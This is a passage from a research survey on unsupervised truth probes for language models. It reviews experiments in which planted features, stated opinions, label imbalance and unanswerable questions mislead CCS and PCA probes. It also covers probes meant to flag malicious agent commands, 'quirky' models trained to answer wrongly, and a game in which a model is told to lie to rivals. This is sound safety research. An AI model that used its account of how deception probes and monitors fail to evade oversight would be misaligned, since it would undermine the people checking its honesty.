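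On these activations they trained CCS, PCA probes and k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters. They used a random probe as the lower baseline and logistic regression trained with labels as the upper baseline. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss. Reporting every result mattered because CCS sometimes found different features from different starting points.

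Each experiment compared a default prompt with a modified one. When Farquhar and colleagues planted a feature at random, they scored the probes on both the dataset's label and the planted feature. A probe that had learned the planted feature would score close to 100% on it and about 50% on the label, while a probe that had learned nothing would score about 50% on both.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

The simplest experiment added "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both copies in a contrast pair ended in the same word, which was unrelated to the review.

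With the default prompts, all three unsupervised methods predicted sentiment well from Chinchilla's activations. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS probes split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

The supervised probe still predicted the sentiment, which suggests that the information was in the activations and the unsupervised methods missed it. Farquhar and colleagues report this probe's accuracy on its own training data, which inflates the score of a probe with thousands of weights. But Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), and set aside 30% of the data for testing. Logistic regression scored 94% on the test data, while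 CCS scored 53% and PCA 51%.

The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, with Chinchilla's activations, the correct choice remained more prominent than the added word, and PCA and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes also detected "Banana" and "Shed".

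### How a word in both copies can mislead a probe

The probe can use the added word even though a feature with the same value in both copies can't give a low CCS loss. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model also represents combinations of features, such as whether "Banana" appears together with "positive". This combination changes when the answer changes, so it can give a low CCS loss.

As before, s is +1 or −1 for the tone of the review and a is +1 or −1 for the answer. Let b be +1 if the added word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed". The product ab has opposite values in the two copies of each pair. Its average over all the texts ending in "positive" is zero, since half of them contain "Banana" and half contain "Shed", so ordinary centring does not remove it.

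Suppose the activations contain sa with strength m along a direction u, and ab with strength w along a perpendicular direction v, with both directions of length one. The difference within a pair is then:

$$d = 2ms\,u + 2wb\,v$$

The differences have a variance of 4m² along u and 4w² along v. If w is larger than m, the first principal component is v, and the PCA probe outputs b, the added word, for every question. Sentiment is still encoded along u, where a supervised probe can find it.

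The confidence loss in CCS favors the direction with the most variation, though CCS doesn't always find that direction. Schouten and Bloem measured this on ordinary IMDB reviews with Llama-2-7b. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average similarity of over 0.5 to the direction of greatest variation, where 1 means identical. Probes trained with only the consistency loss pointed almost entirely away from the few directions with the most variation, and full CCS probes were in between. This would explain why CCS found the added word from some starting points and not from others.

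### An opinion stated in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues accept that no real dataset is likely to have "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every text. They next used a prompt that introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added that Alice thought it was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. They ended the prompt with the question "What do you think?" and the words "I think it is", followed by one of the two answers.

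With Chinchilla's activations, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS probes no longer split into two groups. The pattern was similar in most combinations of model and dataset, and at other layers of Chinchilla. Stating Alice's opinion once was enough to get a clear effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but Farquhar and colleagues had to state it five times for T5-FLAN-XXL.

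Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt are the same, which is a simpler explanation than the probe having found what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the copy ending in "positive" and differ in the copy ending in "negative". In this experiment, the words match exactly when the final word agrees with Alice, just as a label in the original data is true when it matches the review's tone.

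The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so her answer is the natural way to continue the text. A probe for likely continuations would give the same results as a probe for her opinion. The results fit all of these explanations, and in each one the probe has failed to find the sentiment of the review.

### An opinion the prompt only implies

In the DBpedia experiment, Alice chooses between two topics for a text. The prompt begins with three worked examples, all of which she answers correctly in the default version. In the modified version, she gets the two examples about companies wrong, and the prompt includes the explanation that she dislikes capitalism and avoids saying "company". The final question is about a new text on which Alice has stated no opinion, so the probe can't just check whether two words match.

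Farquhar and colleagues made companies the subject of half the texts so that the effect would be easy to see. They used only the other half to choose the sign of each probe. A probe that gave Alice's answers would be wrong on all the texts about companies and right on all the others, so its overall accuracy would be 50%. Choosing the sign on all the texts could therefore have reversed the probe and hidden what it had learned.

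With the default prompt, the probes trained on Chinchilla's activations were accurate on texts about companies and on texts about other topics. With the modified prompt, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. The rest mostly gave the right answers. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, although a plot of the activations showed companies and other topics more clearly separated than with the default prompt.

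The overall accuracy of such a probe can be high. If the fourteen topics in DBpedia were equally common and a probe always gave Alice's answer, it would be wrong on only one text in fourteen, for an accuracy of about 93%. Someone who saw only that average would have no reason to suspect that the probe was systematically wrong about companies.

This is the most realistic of the experiments with Alice, but its evidence is the weakest. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with both prompts, while those on T5-11B were poor with both, apparently because they had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on Mistral-7B, where none of the CCS probes came close to giving Alice's answers about companies and PCA got every company text right. They suspect that model size explains the difference, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters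 as Chinchilla and its activations may represent Alice's opinion less clearly.

Their results for the models' own answers are more encouraging for truth probes. Alice's dislike of companies lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's from 97% to 17%. So at least on Mistral-7B, unsupervised probes recovered the correct topic when the output usually gave the wrong one, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. But it would be a stretch to call the output a lie, because the prompt asks what Alice says, and the wrong topic is the correct prediction of her answer.

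### Three ways to ask the same question

Nobody planted a feature in the last of these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, paired each with a true or false answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably use:

- The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and a request to judge it as true or false.
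- The "literal" prompt added instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
- The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. The creators of TruthfulQA had written this text to improve models' answers.

On Chinchilla, unsupervised probes were less accurate with the default prompt than with either of the other two prompts, and the gap was largest for PCA and k-means. The results for T5-FLAN-XXL were less systematic, and on T5-11B the probes mostly did no better than chance.

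Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. They add that nobody has a principled way to choose a prompt. With TruthfulQA, a researcher can try all three prompts and keep the most accurate, but this requires knowing the answers.

Laurito and colleagues ran the same comparison with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements that includes many misconceptions. The accuracy of PCA rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with the other two, while logistic regression scored 81% with all three. A probe with labels could therefore read the answers from the activations equally well under every prompt, but a probe without labels found them less easily under the default prompt. These results make one possible defence of CCS less convincing. A defender could argue that instructions change how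 the model processes a question, so if the default prompt leads the model to repeat a myth without evaluating it, the activations may contain less knowledge for a probe to find.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the test on TruthfulQA, but the probes' accuracy varied too much for them to draw a conclusion. They also considered many of the questions ambiguous. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes truth directions as sensitive to context.

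### Are planted features a fair test?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that Farquhar and colleagues caused the failures by adding the features to the data. The probes identify favourable film reviews fairly well when the text doesn't include "Banana" or Alice. The effect also gets weaker as the features get more natural. On Chinchilla, the added word and the stated opinion misled all three methods, but the implied opinion misled only about half of the CCS probes.

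I think the objection succeeds against one conclusion and fails against another.

The experiments show that the methods do not favor truth over a planted feature when the planted feature accounts for more of the variation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe where the answers are unknown, because they can leave out a distracting feature only if they know it is there. The experiments can't show how often real data contains a feature more prominent than the right answer, because the researchers planted one in theirs.

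Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to avoid features as crude as "Banana". They are more worried that probes will find other people's beliefs, which they expect powerful models to represent. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) offers some evidence that models do this. The researchers gave a model short stories and trained linear probes, with labels, to predict whether a statement was true given everything in the story and whether the protagonist would believe it. In some parts of the model, linear probes could predict both. But supervised probes can find features that aren't prominent, so this doesn't show that an unsupervised probe would find the protagonist's belief instead of the facts.

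Misleading features also occur without anyone planting them, as with the unpleasant answers in COPA. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found similar failures with more realistic features, such as the political leaning of a statement.

### Removing the feature by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair called cluster normalisation. It sorts the contrast pairs into groups and centres each group separately, instead of centring the whole dataset at once:

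1. Average the activations of the two copies in each pair.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages.
3. Within each group, centre and rescale the x⁺ texts and the x⁻ texts separately.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

Averaging the two copies cancels anything that takes opposite values in them, including whether the answer is correct, but keeps anything they share, such as the word "Banana". The algorithm can therefore separate the "Banana" pairs from the "Shed" pairs without information about which answers are correct.

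In a toy example, an activation goes up by 3 when "Banana" appears with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative", and down by 3 otherwise. It also goes up by 1 when the answer fits the review, and down by 1 when it doesn't. The table gives the activation's value for the copies ending in "positive". The other copies have the opposite values.

| Review | Added word | Ordinary centring | Centred within groups by added word | Centred within groups by tone |
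|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| Favourable | Shed | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Hostile | Banana | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Hostile | Shed | −4 | −1 | −3 |

With ordinary centring, the sign of the activation depends only on the added word. Centring each group separately makes the sign match the sentiment. In the "Banana" group, subtracting the average of +3 leaves +1 for the favourable review and −1 for the hostile one, and the same happens in the "Shed" group.

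The last column shows how the method could go wrong. Both copies also share the review's tone, so the algorithm might group the pairs by tone instead. Centring within those groups would remove the sentiment and leave only the added word. Laurito and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the pair averages contain no information related to knowledge. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. On film reviews it can't be strictly true if the model represents the review's tone at all, so the method depends on the algorithm grouping the pairs by something else.

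### Results of the repair

Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes in each setting on activations from layer 24 of Mistral-7B. They applied cluster normalisation only to the training data and used ordinary centring for the test data, because they wanted a probe that would work on texts outside the original groups. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Data | Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised |
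|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Random word added | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| IMDB | Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim | Default | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim | Literal | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim | Professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The repair recovered much of the accuracy lost to the random words, although CCS and PCA remained at least 13 points below the supervised probe. When the text contained Alice's stated opinion, the repair helped CCS a lot and PCA hardly at all. Only a few of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B had learned her opinion, and most of the others were near chance. Her opinion did distract the probes on other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

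Cluster normalisation usually helped on the five other models too, but it made the probes worse on Phi-2 in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. On DBpedia, Alice's implied opinion did not affect the ordinary probes, so there was nothing to correct. Canavan and colleagues later tried the method on part of their data, and it did not change their conclusions.

On CommonClaim, the repair made almost no difference, and the gap between the prompts remained. Laurito and colleagues included this test to show the limits of their method, which they say can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character the model is simulating.

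Because of the averaging step, cluster normalisation can remove the effect of a feature that both copies share, like an added word or a stated opinion, but not of a feature that applies to only one copy. For example, if most people believe that red enrages bulls, "commonly believed" applies to the copy that says so and not to the copy that denies it. The two values cancel in the average, just as the values for truth do, so the clustering algorithm cannot find the feature and the normalisation leaves it in place.

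## What do balanced datasets with clear answers leave untested?

Balanced datasets with clear answers don't test the conditions in which people would most need an unsupervised probe. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues listed three properties that test datasets often share and real data may lack: no feature is more salient than truth, the labels are balanced, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and the methods they tried usually did worse on them.

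A method that works on simple data may fail on questions whose answers nobody knows. Simple data is still useful in experiments, because when a probe fails on a vague question, it is hard to tell whether the probe or the question caused the failure. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), collected simple, unambiguous statements because they suspected that earlier probes had learned features that merely correlate with truth.

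### How the tests worked

Canavan and colleagues simulated a case where people can't label the task they care about. Each method could use unlabelled examples of that target task, labelled examples of a much easier task, or both. During training, no method had information about which distracting features were present, how the labels were distributed or which questions had answers. The researchers used the target task's real labels only to score the methods and to set performance ceilings.

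They used Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and without any training after the initial text prediction. These were the main methods:

| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for the two answers | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same after worked examples that the model labelled itself, over several rounds | None |
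| Random probe | Uses a random direction | None |
| CCS and PCA probes | Use directions found from contrast pairs | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy task only |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Uses a direction learned from the real task | Real task |

Canavan and colleagues picked each probe's sign by its AUROC on labelled data and took activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and both choices favoured the unsupervised probes.

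### Features more salient than the answer

The first dataset came from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models, and the prompt claimed that the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

- A professor mentioned in the prompt agreed with its numerical answer. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy.
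- It had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy.
- It was in the past or future tense instead of the present. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is the most damaging of the three because it is the most salient. Their work extends the 2023 experiments with Alice's opinion to prompting and to probes trained on an easy task.

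Part of the drop may have another explanation. A professor's opinion is normally evidence about the right answer, so a model that can't solve the problem might reasonably rely on it. Even a probe that accurately reported such a model's conclusion would then score badly. The punctuation and tense tests don't have this problem, and they caused much smaller drops.

The other two datasets naturally contain competing features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated in this data. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly tracked political stance. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched the stance labels better than the correctness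 labels.

Missing knowledge may explain some of this. The wording of a political claim often makes its leaning obvious, but a model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information to judge whether a senator got a budget figure right. Even so, a user whose prompt asked about facts would get the statements confidently sorted by political leaning.

Civil Comments consists of comments from a news site, labelled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar qualities, and doesn't require much factual knowledge. Canavan and colleagues turned these class labels into truth labels, much as Burns and colleagues had done with film reviews, by including in the prompt a claim that the comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. A truth probe should sort the comments differently when the claim changes, because an insult can be toxic without being explicit. But when the claim was about explicitness,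 every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

This is stronger evidence than the "Banana" and "Shed" results, since political leaning and toxicity are properties of ordinary text. It also shows that prompting is a limited remedy. Without labels, the wording of the question is the only way to specify which feature these methods should find, and it had little effect on most of them.

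### How unequal labels weaken the truth signal

As the toy film reviews showed, centring removes the truth signal if the same answer is always right. Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed this while trying to replicate Burns and colleagues' experiments, which used only balanced data.

A dataset of contrast pairs is imbalanced when one of the two answers is right more often than the other. For example, if a dataset asks "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?" about many proposed plans, the right answer will hopefully almost always be "no". Such a dataset still has equal numbers of true and false statements, because every contrast pair contains one of each.

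A simple model shows what happens between perfect balance and complete imbalance. Suppose truth raises an activation by m in a true statement and lowers it by m in a false one, and the first answer is right for a share r of the questions. The average of the x⁺ texts is then m(2r − 1), and the average of the x⁻ texts is the negative of that. After centring, the difference between the two halves of a pair is:

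$$d = \begin{cases} 4m(1 - r) & \text{if the first answer is right} \\ -4mr & \text{if the second answer is right} \end{cases}$$

The variance of these differences is 16m²r(1 − r), which is largest when r is one half.

| First answer right | Difference when the first is right | Difference when the second is right | Truth variance, compared with balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2m | −2m | 100% |
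| 80% | +0.8m | −3.2m | 64% |
| 90% | +0.4m | −3.6m | 36% |
| 99% | +0.04m | −3.96m | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0% |

Imbalance reduces the variance of truth, which makes other features relatively more prominent. If a competing feature has half as much variance as truth in balanced data, and imbalance doesn't affect it, it will have more variance than truth once the same answer is right for more than about 85% of the questions. A PCA probe will then find the competing feature instead.

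Centring can make a probe less accurate even when it finds the right direction. Suppose three questions have differences of +1, −1 and −6 along the truth direction before centring, so the first answer is right for one question and the second answer is right for the other two. Subtracting the average of −2 gives +3, +1 and −4, and the probe now gets the middle question wrong. Angsten and Hays show the same problem in a dataset where a third of the first answers are right and accuracy falls to 66.7%.

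This mistake would not change AUROC. Centring shifts all the differences along a given direction by the same amount, so it changes which side of zero some of them fall on but not their order. In the example, accuracy falls to 67% while AUROC stays at 1. If imbalance lowers AUROC as well, the probe has probably learned a worse direction.

Unbalanced labels seem to have hurt CCS on real data. Angsten and Hays took datasets from the 2022 experiments, dropped some of the positive or negative examples, and retrained CCS. Accuracy and AUROC both fell considerably on IMDB once the labels reached a 20/80 split. The decline was smaller on RTE and became considerable at 10/90. They found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, but thought the losses were large enough to seriously hamper its use.

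They also point out that a researcher needs labels to guarantee a balanced dataset, so the 2022 experiments were not fully unsupervised. When a question offers two candidate answers, a researcher can easily avoid this problem by putting them in random order, which makes "choice 1" right about half the time without anyone having to know the correct answer. This doesn't work for a yes-no question about a dangerous plan, because "no" always means the same thing.

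### Maths solutions and malicious commands

Canavan and colleagues tested imbalance on GSM8K by showing the model one solution at a time and varying the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. They measured AUROC on a separate test set. Compared with balanced data, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected from the argument about centring, but about as well or better when all of them were incorrect.

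This surprised the researchers, because centring should remove a constant truth signal in both cases. One possible explanation, which isn't theirs, is that the signal varies because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. If two wrong solutions have differences of −1 and −6, centring leaves +2.5 and −2.5, which still vary along the truth direction. If correct solutions are all about equally convincing, training only on them would leave little variation to find. The result may therefore depend on this particular set of solutions and might not hold for others.

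The second test used data from the Ctrl-Z experiment, in which GPT-4o mini carried out computer tasks by issuing written commands. In some runs it did the task honestly, and in others it also tried to download and run dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues kept 3,438 sequences of ten commands and asked whether each sequence was suspicious. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of their training sets, and no task appeared in both the training and the test data.

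This setup is much closer to how someone might use a truth probe for safety, and the results were worse. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87. It wasn't trained on the command data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the smaller model, the same type of probe reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

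Canavan and colleagues report, however, that performance was already low with balanced data, so imbalance wasn't the main problem. They attribute the low performance to salient features such as answer length. Unbalanced data often lowered performance further.

A probe trained only on statements comparing numbers ranked safe commands above malicious ones 87% of the time. This supports the idea that the larger model has a fairly general feature for correct answers. But part of the score could reflect who wrote the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe trained on number comparisons has no obvious reason to use that difference, but the experiment can't rule it out.

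### Questions without a definite answer

In a contrast pair, one of the two answers is supposed to be right. But people disagree about whether the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental liberty because their values differ, and neither "true" nor "false" is the correct label. The format also forces an answer to factual questions that are too hard for the model.

CCS penalizes a probe for being uncertain about questions that have no answer. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to both options gives a loss of 0.25, while confidently choosing one gives a loss of zero. If half the training questions have no answer, a probe that is properly uncertain about them has an average loss of at least 0.125. A probe that confidently chooses an answer to each of them can have a lower loss.

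Canavan and colleagues tested what happens by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value statements, some typically liberal and some typically conservative. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political statements. To measure this, they calculated how much of the variance in the combined scores came from differences among the maths scores:

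$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here G stands for the maths scores and P for the political ones, and μ is the average of each. Suppose a method gives +1 to correct solutions and −1 to incorrect ones, in equal numbers. These are some possible results:

| Scores for the political statements | Relative confidence |
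|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1 and half −1 | 50% |
| All +1 | 67% |
| All +3 | 18% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths questions, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, this means the political scores varied at least two-thirds as much as the maths scores. Someone looking only at the scores could not tell that only one set of questions had right answers.

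The methods failed in different ways. CCS had largely learned to separate maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. It labelled opinions as if they were facts, and each round of self-labelled examples could reinforce this pattern.

The supervised ceiling did well because Canavan and colleagues trained it to output 0.5 for political statements. This shows that a linear probe can give suitable scores on this data, but the probe may have relied on recognising political topics, which wouldn't help with a maths problem that is too hard for the model.

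Similar failures occur with factual sentences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate. A model can't have learned whether the statements about invented things are true. The researchers trained several supervised probes to separate true statements from false ones and let them abstain when their scores were inconclusive. The probes still often labelled the statements about invented things as true or false with confidence.

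Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had more success with a probe that has separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which is a problem for methods like CCS that place both on one line. They didn't test CCS, and they acknowledge that made-up statements may not represent all the ways a model can lack an answer. Their probe might also be partly detecting strange names.

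How well a probe for unanswerable questions transfers between datasets seems to depend on why the questions have no answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that probes for missing information transferred well between maths datasets (AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.97) and between datasets of questions about a passage (0.77 to 0.90). Probes for facts that nobody knows transferred poorly to maths. That difference shrank when the researchers controlled for wording, so they consider the matter unresolved. A separate probe could perhaps filter out some unanswerable questions before a truth probe scores the rest, but training it would require labelled examples.

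Treating such statements as true may also shift a model's measured beliefs. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that counting newly invented statements as true generally shifted these beliefs more than counting well-known fictional statements as true.

### Ensembles and mixed supervision

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine many probes in an ensemble, hoping that at least some would track truth. They used either random directions or the main directions of variation, 128 or 256 at a time.

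They combined the probes without labels by adding them one at a time and reversing any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. The weakness of this method is that if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

The other idea was to use labels from the easy task to favour the right directions. One version trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus a supervised loss for the easy one. Another weighted each direction in an ensemble based on its AUROC on number comparisons. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so a direction that detects only politics should get little weight.

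Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR, but they still picked up toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble weighted by the easy task ranked the maths solutions poorly. Giving every probe in an ensemble the same variance made the results worse when the professor's opinion was present.

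### Failures nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, including training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. They also acknowledge that mixing maths problems with political opinions is unrealistic and makes it easy for a method to separate the two sources. Resampling the data using rough labels from zero-shot answers might reduce imbalance, but a salient feature or an unanswerable question could corrupt those labels too. None of the tests involved a model that deliberately interferes with attempts to read its knowledge.

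The researchers could find all these failures because they had the labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could measure the method's accuracy on those cases, so high accuracy on maths problems might be the only evidence that it works. If the probe had learned to sort cases by length or tone, it would still return confident scores, and its users might not discover the problem until it had missed something catastrophic.

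## What test data could tell truth apart from a rival feature?

To tell a truth probe from a probe for something else, researchers need test cases where the two would give different answers. In the original film reviews, an answer counts as true exactly when it matches the review's tone, so no test case can separate truth from its most obvious rival, agreement with that tone. Several groups have since built datasets that separate truth from its rivals. Some trained models to answer wrongly in certain contexts, and others labelled statements by whether the model has reason to know they are false.

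### Two probes and four kinds of review

Suppose we have two perfect probes for the film reviews with Alice's opinion added. One detects the review's sentiment and the other detects Alice's opinion.

| | Alice thinks it's positive | Alice thinks it's negative |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | Both probes answer "positive" | Sentiment probe: "positive". Alice probe: "negative" |
| Hostile review | Sentiment probe: "negative". Alice probe: "positive" | Both probes answer "negative" |

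The sentiment probe and the Alice probe are both 100% accurate on reviews where Alice is right, so adding ten thousand more such reviews wouldn't help to tell them apart. On reviews where she is wrong, the sentiment probe still scores 100% and the Alice probe scores 0%.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as it could with Alice's answers about companies. If she is wrong about only 5% of the reviews, the Alice probe is still 95% accurate, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for the reviews she gets right and those she gets wrong.

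Researchers should also choose the probe's sign from the reviews Alice got right. Choosing it from the reviews she got wrong would reverse a probe that tracks her opinion and give it a perfect score.

Researchers can easily separate Alice's opinion from the right answer because they write her opinion themselves. To separate truth from agreement with the text, they need to ask about the world instead of the review's tone. For example, if a review wrongly claims that a film won ten Oscars and the question is whether it did, the answer that fits the text is "yes" but the true answer is "no".

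### Models that make Bob's mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the right answer from the model's own output. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a simple rule that leads to systematic mistakes when the prompt contains the name Bob.

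| Dataset | Question | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "nobody" |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Whether the proposed answer appears in the accompanying passage |
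| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's most populous city |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Whether it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one |

The first three reuse existing language-processing datasets and cover sentiment and entailment. The others cover arithmetic and facts about cities and books. There is no topic dataset, and BoolQ is not included.

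The wrong answers come from plausible mistakes. The SNLI rule, for example, imitates a known flaw in that dataset, whose annotators left clues to the label in their wording. *Truth-value judgment in language models* notes that the label can be predicted from the second sentence alone. A probe that had learned to rely on negation words would therefore match Bob's answers.

In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the examples with Alice's name and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check easy answers but need the probe for hard ones. To score a probe, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour it recovered:

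$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's examples. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe that scored 0.70 would recover half of the gap. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered.

| Probe | Amazon reviews | SNLI | SciQ | Average across datasets |
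|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 92 | 86 | 40 | 75 |
| CCS | 93 | 35 | 28 | 54 |
| PCA probe | 82 | 37 | 47 | 54 |
| CCS, trained on all examples | 28 | −4 | −61 | 15 |
| PCA probe, trained on all examples | 65 | 18 | −88 | 36 |

These results are encouraging for truth probes in general, because every method in the comparison recovered some of the truth on average when trained on Alice's easy examples, even though the model's output followed Bob. With examples of all difficulties, the best supervised probe recovered 89% of the gap and CCS recovered 66%.

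CCS did as well as supervised training on Amazon reviews but far worse on SNLI, so testing it only on sentiment would have made it look much better than it is.

The last two rows weaken the main argument for unsupervised probes. Burns defended CCS on the grounds that researchers can train it on the questions they care about. Here, doing so reduced the average recovery from 54% to 15%. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the PCA probe don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. They don't establish the cause, but the fuller data may contain more prominent features unrelated to the right answer, as in the experiments with planted words.

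One advantage of CCS was that its score on Bob's examples could be predicted well from its score on Alice's, while supervised probes with similar scores on Alice's examples sometimes scored very differently on Bob's. In the later layers, some supervised probes followed the model's output and gave Bob's answers. The researchers dealt with this by using the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one, usually a layer near the middle of the model.

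Quirky models are still a fairly easy test, because their developers trained them on both correct and wrong answers, with a name in the prompt indicating which to give. In four of the datasets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* something is true, so his wrong answer is the right answer to the question as worded. Mallen and colleagues mention but did not test a harder case, in which a model, like the human simulator, never tracks truth but gives the right answer wherever people can check it.

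### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on Alice's examples could learn either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity with a simple game. The model's instructions contain a secret value, 0 or 1. A user says they are an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

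| User | Secret value | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels for truth are identical to the labels for the prescribed answer. Training a "truth probe" is then the same calculation as training a "prescribed-answer probe" and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

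The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rivals. AUROC measures how often an item labelled 1 scores higher than an item labelled 0. Since swapping all the labels reverses every comparison, the same probe's scores on rival conversations must satisfy:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that follows the prescribed answer perfectly will have an AUROC of 0 for truth. This score is not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

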